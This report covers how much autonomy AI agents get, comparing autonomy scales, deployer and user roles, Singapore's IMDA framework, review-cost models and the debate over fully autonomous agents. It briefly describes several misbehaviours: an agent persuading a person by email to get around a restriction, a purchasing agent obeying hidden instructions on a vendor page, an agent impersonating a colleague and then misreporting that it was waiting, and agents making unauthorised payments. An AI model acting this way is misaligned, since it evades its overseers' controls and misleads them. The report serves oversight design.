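# How much autonomy to give AI systems: public participation, disclosure and adaptive rules

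## What an AI system's autonomy is and who sets it

An AI agent is software that combines one or more AI models with tools so that it can act towards a goal as well as produce text. It might send a message, run code, edit a file or make a payment. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its design lets it act without a person's involvement. Somebody has to choose how much autonomy each agent has, and the choice affects how useful the agent is and how much damage it can do before anyone notices.

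Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. *What agentic AI is and does*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws on an OECD expert group and gives a description close to the one above. For control, the exact wording matters less than a practical difference from chatbots. A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can do harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

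### Capability, action-space and autonomy

Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is what an agent is able to do whatever its permissions, and from action-space, which is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with two agents. One can call a calculator but cannot browse the web, and it runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of calculations unsupervised. It has a tiny action-space and high autonomy. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before it continues, so it has a large action-space and low autonomy. Capability determines neither autonomy nor action-space. A developer can make a model with excellent test scores consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple job.

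Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations, with an "allowed autonomy level" that reflects how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists these controls on autonomy: system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), permissions to call outside services, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and the orchestration code that links an agent's steps.

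The separation has a limit. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, warn that an agent could get around a hard-coded restriction by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. An agent that is allowed to send email would break no rule by doing this. The more capable the agent, the less a deployer can tell from its list of tools what it can bring about, so a short list alone may offer little protection.

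### Five levels, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They use an example to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. A user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent uses the same model, which can operate a computer, the same tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and so on) and the same machine, which it shares with the user.

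At level 1 the user is an operator. The user decides to start with published reports and move on to datasets later. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions. It carries out nothing the user has not asked for or approved.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who directly edits the agent's draft plan. The user delegates the reading and summarising to the agent but handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its work.

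That option may be unavailable at level 3, where the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the whole project, and the user influences it through messages and comments. For example, if the user objects that data analysis is premature until they have seen the research questions, the agent removes that step from its plan. It also asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes.

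At the later levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user does much less. At level 4 the user is an approver and specifies beforehand which actions need consent, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments, chooses its own datasets, and stops only when it needs the user to proceed, for instance when an analysis tool requires an access key. At the end it proposes a bullet-pointed report for the user to approve or reject. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent makes every decision in the report and delivers it finished, with code and charts.

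An older vocabulary describes people as in, on or out of "the loop". In the OECD's version, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, a system with a human in the loop acts only if the person approves, a system with a human on the loop acts unless the person steps in, and a system with the human out of the loop acts entirely on its own. The five levels correspond only roughly to these categories.

| Level | User's role | User's means of control | Nearest loop phrase |
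|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs all the work | In the loop |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the work, takes over | In the loop for shared decisions, on the loop for the agent's own tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers questions, comments, pauses | In the loop where the agent waits for an answer, otherwise on it |
| 4 | Approver | Consents or refuses at set points | In the loop at those points, on or out of it elsewhere |
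| 5 | Observer | Reads logs, can shut everything down | Out of the loop |

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that a human "in the loop" differs in kind from a human "on the loop". They use "gate" for a person in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts, and "switch" for a person on the loop, who can only veto its actions. If the person is away, a system with a gate does nothing, while a system with a switch goes ahead. The OECD (2022) classed a credit-scoring system as human on the loop, which under this definition means that its scores take effect unless somebody objects.

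Baum and Laux also show why one label rarely fits a whole machine, using the example of a car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The term "out of the loop" is also used inconsistently. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent that acts alone "with occasional guidance", but under Baum and Laux's definition an observer with a working off-switch would still be on the loop. It is safer for a rule to state which actions require prior consent than to rely on the phrase.

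*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces them, through the car industry's levels of driving automation, to a much older ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Rival scales use confusingly similar words. Lassiter and Bent use "consultant" for the AI's role at level 2, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at level 3.

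In real products, the levels describe modes of use more than whole systems. Staufer and colleagues applied the levels to 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business workflow agents ran at levels 1 to 2 while a person was configuring them and often at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. These ratings reflect how much autonomy the designs allow, not how much users choose to give the agents. ChatGPT Agent ranged from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4 in one interface, so a user might not know in advance which request would have consequences.

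A lower level is not necessarily safer either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that role-based levels leave out the mental load each role puts on a person. An approver has to judge every decision as an expert in the task would, keep track of a multi-step plan and remember what the agent has already done. Feng and colleagues similarly concede that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy click before it does what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry about the same risk.

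### Who controls which setting

Shavit and colleagues name three parties. The developer makes the model, and so broadly sets its capability and default behaviour, such as whether it asks for clarification of ambiguous instructions. The deployer builds and runs a system on top of the model. It writes the system prompt, connects the tools, designs the interface and sets the approval points, the steps at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. The user gives the agent its goal, supplies or withholds passwords and spending authority, and answers its requests for approval.

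A company can hold several of these roles or share one with other companies. For a scheduling assistant that runs on OpenAI's model and infrastructure, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with the firm that builds the app. European Union law defines the roles differently. Baum and Laux explain that under EU law, the "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, while "deployer" applies only to whoever uses the system under their own authority. A firm that builds an app can therefore be a deployer as Shavit and colleagues define the term and a provider under EU law.

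The split also leaves gaps in what each party knows. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers assemble agents from templates. It requires approval for actions by default, though Staufer and colleagues note that agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of its templates, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Workplaces often have a further gap. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that the person using an AI system is not always the one who selected its autonomy level or who answers for the results. An employee may count as the "user" in every framework but have no say in the system's autonomy level.

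Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical shopping error to illustrate how control over an agent is divided. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked any action that lacked explicit approval, and the user could have refused to let the agent make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent before taking payment.

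These remedies change different properties of the agent. Better training improves how well it follows the user's goals, the deployer's approval rule lowers its autonomy, and withholding purchasing authority shrinks its action-space. None of them makes the ticket refundable, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. That is a good reason to ask which irreversible actions an agent could take before asking who should approve them. The example also shows how it can become unclear who is responsible, since each party can blame another that might have stopped the purchase.

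The same white paper proposed seven practices. Deployers or users should test whether the agent suits the task, limit the actions it can take and require approval for high-stakes ones. Developers should give it cautious defaults, such as assuming that users do not want their money spent. Deployers should make its actions and reasoning clear to the user, and they or the user can add a second AI system to monitor it. Agents in high-stakes dealings should be traceable to an accountable person. Someone must always be able to shut the agent down gracefully. Shavit and colleagues called the list insufficient even for the systems of 2023, and it contains no method for stopping attackers from hijacking an agent. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore issued a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it that May,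 and the framework's first step is to assess and limit the risks.

### What autonomy gains and what it risks

The most obvious benefit of autonomy is that it saves the user time. A programmer who describes a feature can let an agent write the code, run it, check the result and fix errors without prompting each step. Autonomy can also let one person serve more people. Shavit and colleagues imagine a radiology agent that compiles scan reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions, so the radiologist could see many more patients. In some work, a person's involvement may make the result worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that when material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's corrections could introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. This is their main argument for ever building a level 5 agent, along with cases where the agent works in a closed environment and its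 mistakes cannot affect anything outside it.

Most of this is argument and illustration, not measurement. Companies seem to find it persuasive, though. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of respondents, across 1,993 companies, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They also caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

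However, small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. An agent that checks its own work can do better, so autonomy can help correct errors as well as compound them. But some mistakes leave nothing to check. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files, leak private data or make unauthorised payments. They also repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator will be when it fails.

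Other harms fall on people who had no say in how much autonomy the system was given. A software firm that believes its rival lets coding agents run unsupervised may feel forced to do the same, and its customers then get software with security flaws. Shavit and colleagues also describe a lender whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with just enough staff to cover those failures. A rare fault that disabled all the chatbots at once would halt lending, harming applicants who had no say in the staffing.

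Public participation can give people like those applicants a say in which risks are acceptable and which decisions to keep for humans. Disclosure can let outsiders check a product's actual level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues, for example, propose autonomy certificates, in which a third party states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Adaptive rules specify in advance the evidence or date on which a limit will be tightened, loosened or reconsidered, which can prevent the limit from staying in place after the facts behind it have changed.

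## Choosing a level of autonomy for a given task

A deployer rarely needs to give an agent the same level of autonomy for every action. The deployer can let the agent read files without asking, require it to ask before paying anyone, and prevent it from deleting records. Deciding which level suits each action is the hard part.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives a sequence of steps for making that decision. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5, the May revision, has four dimensions. Organisations should assess and limit the risks before deployment, keep people accountable for what agents do, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and equip users to use agents responsibly. If monitoring finds an anomaly, the organisation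 assesses the risks again. The choice of autonomy falls mostly under the first dimension.

### From the task to the settings

Suppose a housing office wants an agent to handle rent support, a payment to tenants who cannot cover their rent. (The office and all its numbers are invented.)

The office begins by describing the task, including how much error it can tolerate. At this stage, the office may find that part of the job doesn't need an agent. IMDA points out that fixed, rule-following software suits some tasks better. If a set formula based on income and household size determines the amount of support, an ordinary program can calculate it. The agent is more useful for messy work, such as reading payslips and asking tenants for missing documents.

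Next, the office lists every action the agent could take. It has to base the list on the agent's tools and permissions, not its job description, because an agent with access to the payment system can do anything that access allows. The list is hardest to write for computer-use agents, which can do almost anything a person could do with a screen and browser.

Then the office rates each action. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on:

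- how much error the field tolerates
- whether the agent can see sensitive data or reach systems outside the organisation
- whether it can change data or only read it, and how wide its range of actions is
- how easily someone could reverse those actions

Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, and the complexity of the agent's set-up (for example, several agents handing work to each other). It also rises when an outside supplier runs the agent and the organisation cannot fully inspect it. Outside access counts under both headings because data can leak out and an attacker's instructions can get in.

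IMDA's list has no separate entry for who bears the harm. The office should add one, because it bears the cost of an overpayment itself, but an underpayment harms a tenant who had no part in choosing the agent.

This is slightly circular, because autonomy is one of the factors that raise likelihood and is also what the office is trying to set. The office can get round this by rating each action at a proposed level of autonomy, then rating it again at a lower level if the risk comes out too high.

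Finally, the office sets action-space and autonomy separately. A smaller action-space caps the damage an error can do. Lower autonomy gives a person the chance to stop the error first, which helps only if the person notices it. The housing office's first draft might look like this:

| Action | Chance of error | Harm, and who bears it | Can the office undo it? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application | Low | Leak of a tenant's private data | No | Agent acts alone, with access to open cases only |
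| Ask for a missing document | Moderate | Delay for the tenant | Mostly, with a second message | Agent acts alone |
| Pay the calculated amount | Low | Wrong payment, for office or tenant | Partly, and slowly | Approval, if review is worth its cost |
| Change a tenant's bank details | Low, but fraudsters will try | Lost rent money, for the tenant | Rarely | Agent has no access |
| Refuse an application | Moderate | Possible loss of a home, for the tenant | Perhaps too late | A person decides |

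IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits with access controls where they can, since a model may use a tool despite written instructions not to. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, though the agent can still make mistakes within those limits.

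### How two companies set their limits

Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the resulting tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
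|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status queries | Settle the ticket with the person who raised it, with no engineer involved |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Mapping corrections, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

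A reviewer also audits a cross-section of tier 1 tickets biweekly. The design is sensible, and leaving a tenth of the work unautomated is probably its best feature. But "fully reversible" seems too generous a label for access requests. Dayos can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot undo what somebody read or copied before then. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier, so outsiders cannot tell whether 60% is a cautious or reckless share.

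Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets limits by type of action in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run a command on the computer, but that approval can be permanent for that project or command. Users and organisations can loosen or tighten the defaults for each project.

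How long an approval lasts matters a lot because each permanent approval removes a future approval point. An agent can gradually come to run alone without anyone deciding to raise its level of autonomy. Tencent's CodeBuddy partly addresses this by asking again when a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

### How errors compound over many steps

Rating actions one at a time can understate the risk of a task that involves many of them, because small errors compound. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. Raising the reliability of each step from 99.5% to 99.9% therefore cuts failures in a 20-step task from roughly one in ten to one in fifty.

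Independence means that the result of one step carries no information about the result of the next. Real agents do not behave like this. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on simulated software services, with tasks that ran alone or in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single tasks. Multiplying the single-task rates together predicted that they would pass 41% of the 20-task chains, and they actually passed 74%. (That leaves out chains that no model ever passed. With those included, the figure was 61%.)

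Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the end of each chain and the earlier steps on which the result depended. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, meaning that a model that copes with the early parts of an environment tends to cope with the later parts too. So pⁿ can be much too pessimistic. Performance still fell as chains got longer, though, and a drop from 93% to 74% would matter in practice.

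Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that agents repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. This affects how much damage follows the first mistake, but not the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how each step goes when every earlier step has gone well.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

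Wang and colleagues also traced the original fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The findings rely on annotation by an AI model, Claude, and because the sample included only failed runs, they don't measure how often runs fail. They still suggest that a single approval point at the end of a long task comes late.

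The same study gives a reason to be careful about "reversible" ratings. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

For these reasons, a deployer should repeatedly measure how reliably the system completes the whole task. When Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task, the models solved 85% to 92% of tasks at least once, but 42% to 86% all five times. The second range is the relevant one for an agent that moves real money, because it cannot undo earlier bad payments by getting a later one right.

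### When review is worth its cost

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, each error costs L on average, reviewers catch a share q of the errors in time, and each review costs c. Without review, the expected loss per action is pL. With review, it is the cost of the review plus the loss from the errors that slip through, c + p(1 − q)L. Review is cheaper when

p × q × L > c

or in words, when the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss exceeds the cost of a review.

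In the housing office, 2% of the agent's payments are wrong, the average loss per error is $400, and a review costs $4. Reviews save more than they cost only if reviewers catch more than 50% of the errors. If they catch 80%, each review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $400 = $6.40. If they catch 14%, it saves $1.12. Over 10,000 payments, the office loses $80,000 with no review. Reviewing every payment brings the total cost, including the reviewers' time, to $56,000 at the 80% catch rate and $108,800 at the 14% rate. The office cannot assume that its reviewers catch more than half of the errors just because somebody clicks "approve" on every payment.

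Reviewers who catch few errors may still be worth paying if the office has them check only the payments most likely to be wrong. Suppose all the errors fall in one tenth of the payments, such as those to tenants whose income has just changed. The error rate in that group would be 20%, and even reviewers who catch only 14% of errors would save an average of $11.20 per review.

To do this well, someone has to know which payments are risky, and the agent is an obvious candidate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule that the agent should pass a decision to a person when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). For the housing office, that threshold is 1 − 4/400, or 99%. The rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold drops to 98.75%, and if they catch 14%, it drops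 to about 93%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in caution. GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead unless its expected accuracy fell below about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano was about 91%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a referral and let it reason for longer, its share of cost-optimal choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

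These models are weaker than the best of late 2026, so the exact numbers may not apply to those. I expect the differences between models to persist in some form, though, so a deployer that swaps one model for another should test the referral behaviour again.

The review test counts only the losses that someone enters into it, and an office that underpays a tenant may record the error as a saving. The test also treats a wrongful refusal as only a financial loss, although the tenant may have a right to a correct decision and an explanation regardless of savings elsewhere.

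The test can also miss rare disasters. If each payment carried a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a $2 million fraud, that would add $20 to the expected loss per payment, more than double the $8 from ordinary errors. Yet the office would have about a 90% chance of making 10,000 payments without such a fraud. The test is useful for frequent, modest, recoverable errors, but a deployer should not use it to justify removing safeguards against rare disasters.

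### A model in which partial autonomy is best

The review test gives an all-or-nothing answer for each class of action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a model in which the best answer can lie in between. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the cost of one review, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is then

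T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviewing some of the actions, and the second is the harm from those that go unreviewed. β (beta) makes that harm grow faster as autonomy rises, because one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. The book's example is a purchasing agent that reads hidden instructions on a vendor's web page and then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

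If β is above zero and harm (h) is below the cost of review (c), the share of unreviewed actions that minimizes total cost is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 0.3 of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. (The book describes harm in this case as "a third", which would give 67%.) With harm at 0.8 of the review cost, the share drops to 8%. If harm exceeds the cost of review, the share is zero.

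The housing office is a good check on the model. Its expected harm per payment is $8 and a review costs $4, so under the model it should review every payment. The simple test gives the same result when reviewers catch 80% of errors but the opposite result when they catch 14%, because the model treats review as removing all the harm. At the 14% rate, an office following the model would keep paying for reviews that lose it $2.88 per payment.

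The simple test has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for errors that spread. If the agent misreads a rule and repeats the mistake across forty payments, the loss is $16,000 rather than $400, so catching the first mistake is worth far more than the test implies. An office would do best to use the catch rate from the test and account for spreading errors as the model does.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so its percentages show only the shape of the trade-off. They add two constraints: the law may require a person's involvement in some decisions regardless of the trade-off, and an organisation has a limited number of reviewers. The result is a schedule that sets the level of autonomy for each class of action, much like the table for the housing office.

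### Capping autonomy at the accountability an organisation accepts

*Separating Capability from Permission*, which ExxonMobil staff published in July 2026, rates each system twice so that a better model does not automatically get more autonomy. Cost calculations can give the impression that it should.

The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1, a person does the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it acts under supervision. At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed constraints without needing approval for each step. At A5, people set only the policy.

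Capability determines the highest permission a system could have. Reviewers then assess the risk and choose a lower level if it is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system. In all cases, an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

ExxonMobil applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its makers rated it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. They also limit each component to three or four reasoning steps, because models become less reliable over longer chains. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice (A2), because a wrong equipment decision could endanger people and can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

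The separation seems right to me. It lets an organisation change an agent's freedom without pretending that the agent's ability has changed, and it requires whoever wants the higher level to argue for it. The cap on accountability is weaker than it sounds, because a company can easily accept accountability if it does not expect to be held to account or could not pay for the damage if it were. A reckless firm would accept a great deal of accountability and therefore qualify for a great deal of autonomy under this rule. The cap works only alongside a separate assessment of whether the risk is acceptable, and the proposal relies on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires for that assessment.

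The permission scale also needs work because it mixes autonomy with scope. A1 covers a single local task and A5 covers a whole organisation, so an agent that does one tiny job unsupervised, such as the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe, does not fit naturally at any level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* avoids this problem by using separate five-level scales for the human role and the agent's operational reach.

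The case for keeping the engineering system at A2 also depends on an engineer being able to catch a flawed recommendation. But according to the same passage, nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent source of truth. If so, engineers may catch few of the flaws, and the system's advice may have more influence on decisions than the label suggests.

### Who does the rating

All these methods depend on people's ratings of likelihood and severity, and raters can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, three experts scored responses for likelihood of harm, among other things. The reliability of a single expert's score for likelihood of harm was 0.161, where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 is considered poor. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, where a deployer most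 needs a reliable rating.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, eight people answered fixed questions about each threat. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls. Their scores were identical for 60% of the controls and within one level for 96.7%. They tended to differ where documents described a safeguard but the assessors could find no direct evidence of it.

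The tasks differ too much to compare cleanly, but I think narrow questions about checkable facts produce steadier ratings. "Can this agent send money outside the organisation?" is a better question than "How risky is this agent?"

Consistency does not stop self-interest from biasing the ratings, however. The people who know an agent best are often those who want to use it, and small biases compound. *VITAL* (2026), a scheme for AI agents in drug development, starts with a base risk score and applies multipliers for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. If an optimistic team set all four numbers 20% too low, no single rating would look dishonest, but simple multiplication would give a final score only 41% of what it should be.

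*Recursive Governance* (2026) has the head of the business line score an agent's potential impact and requires the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign. This partial safeguard is better than letting one enthusiast decide, but both signatories work for the organisation that saves money when the agent runs alone. In the housing office, the tenants would carry much of the risk but would not be among the signatories.

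## Which decisions should stay with people

One way to protect people like the housing office's tenants is to require deployers to leave certain decisions to a person, however well the agent scores. Such proposals range from a ban on a whole type of agent to laws about a single decision, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the broadest proposal. They rank agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, how to use its tools, and whether to keep going. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this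 "beyond predefined constraints".

The argument's premises are that risk to people rises as they give up control, and that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. If both are true, removing the remaining human control adds risk without a clear benefit.

To support the premise about risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted the claims under 14 values and judged how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that it increases risks to privacy, safety and security, among others. Their reasoning about security is the most convincing. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to contact them that nobody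 thought to block.

These are judgements about documents, though, and they include no measured rates of harm. The scale also combines two factors, because an agent that can write any code has more possible actions as well as less supervision. The calculator agent described earlier runs with no supervision and can do very little damage. So ceding control adds much risk only if the agent can do something harmful that a person would have stopped.

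The definition also puts many coding agents at the top of the scale because they write and run code, even though they need the user's approval for each command. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude them, but then the danger comes at least as much from the lack of constraints as from the lack of human control.

The premise that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list five values (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) for which both benefits and risks may grow with autonomy. For sustainability, they suggest that more autonomous systems may find unforeseen solutions to environmental problems. Stopping short of full autonomy would presumably mean missing some of those solutions. A constrained agent might still find most of them, but the paper doesn't compare the same task at two levels of autonomy.

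In the paper's historical example, from 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. This is good evidence for keeping a person between a warning and a nuclear launch, but much weaker evidence about an agent that sorts invoices, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it the next day.

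### What refusing autonomy costs

The opposing case begins with the fact that people also make mistakes when they intervene. The cost test in the previous section counted the errors that reviewers catch but ignored the correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. Suppose again that the agent gets a share p of decisions wrong and reviewers catch and correct a share q of those errors. If they also spoil a share r of the correct decisions, review reduces the total number of errors only if

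p × q > (1 − p) × r

In the housing office, the agent gets 2% of 10,000 payments wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them remove 160. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct payments, they add 98 errors. That leaves 138 errors, so review is still worthwhile on this measure.

Now suppose that a better model gets only 0.2% of payments wrong, or 20 in all. The same reviewers, who are as accurate as before, remove 16 errors and add about 100, leaving roughly 104. Tenants get about five times as many wrong payments as they would if the agent worked alone. A rule that a person must always check would keep the review in place even though it adds more errors than it removes.

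Some environments also limit the harm an agent can do. An agent in a simulation with no outside connections can delete every file it finds without hurting anyone. Banning the development of such agents, rather than their release, would prevent researchers from finding out safely how they fail. But the protection ends when somebody uses the agent's output outside the simulation, for example when an engineer copies code it wrote, along with any errors, into a live system.

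Finally, refusing autonomy can also harm people. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention agents that could help a blind person navigate a busy staircase and robots that could defuse bombs. A guide that waited for approval before each warning would be useless. In the housing office, if staff can decide 50 applications a day and 1,000 arrive at once, the last tenants wait 20 working days, and some landlords will evict them before then. The office may underestimate this harm because its accounts show wrong payments but probably not evictions during the delay.

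Feng and colleagues take a position between the two sides in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They expect the risks of the highest level to outweigh the benefits in most cases, and would accept careful development only where user intervention makes the result worse or the environment is closed. The burden of proof is on the developer, who could show that intervention does harm by running the same tasks with and without a user.

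The two papers disagree less than the title of the first suggests. A closed environment is a predefined constraint, so an agent confined to one is arguably not fully autonomous in the sense that Mitchell and colleagues oppose. The harder case is an agent that works outside a closed environment and demonstrably does better without human involvement. Mitchell and colleagues answer that "humans should always maintain some level of control", even over artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work). But if human involvement increases the number of errors, reducing errors can't justify it, and the principle needs some other support.

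### Three grounds for reserving a decision

People give at least three reasons for keeping a decision in human hands: the machine makes mistakes, nobody can undo the harm, or the person affected has a claim to a human judgement. These reasons often apply together, but better technology affects them differently.

The argument from error weakens as systems improve. At some point the agent makes so few mistakes that reviewers catch almost nothing, and they may start to do more harm than good, as in the example above. Anyone who reserves a decision for people only because the agent is unreliable should be willing to hand it over to the agent once it is reliable enough.

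Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. A better model helps by making irreversible losses rarer, but each loss is just as large and permanent. It is also hard to prove that such losses are rare. If an agent makes n independent decisions without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the chance of a ruinous fraud is below one in 100,000 per payment, the housing office would need about 300,000 payments without one. At 10,000 payments a year, that would take 30 years, and a new model may behave differently enough that the office has to restart the count.

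This reason for keeping the decision with a person weakens if the action changes. If the office holds the first payment to any new bank account for three days and alerts the tenant by post and phone, it can recover from many fraudulent account changes. That would justify giving the agent more autonomy, even if the agent stayed the same.

A person can have a claim to a human judgement even when the machine is right. If software could predict a jury's verdict perfectly, most people would still think a defendant was entitled to a trial, in which somebody hears the defence, weighs it and answers for the result. A tenant who loses rent support may want something similar on a smaller scale, which more accurate software does not provide.

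This claim is the most contestable of the three. Many tenants would rather have a correct answer today than a sympathetic hearing next month, and an official who clicks "refuse" without reading the file gives them neither. The claim covers only decisions about people, so it is no reason to stop an AI agent from restarting a server. It is strongest when a decision imposes a serious burden, and the person affected can reasonably waive the claim.

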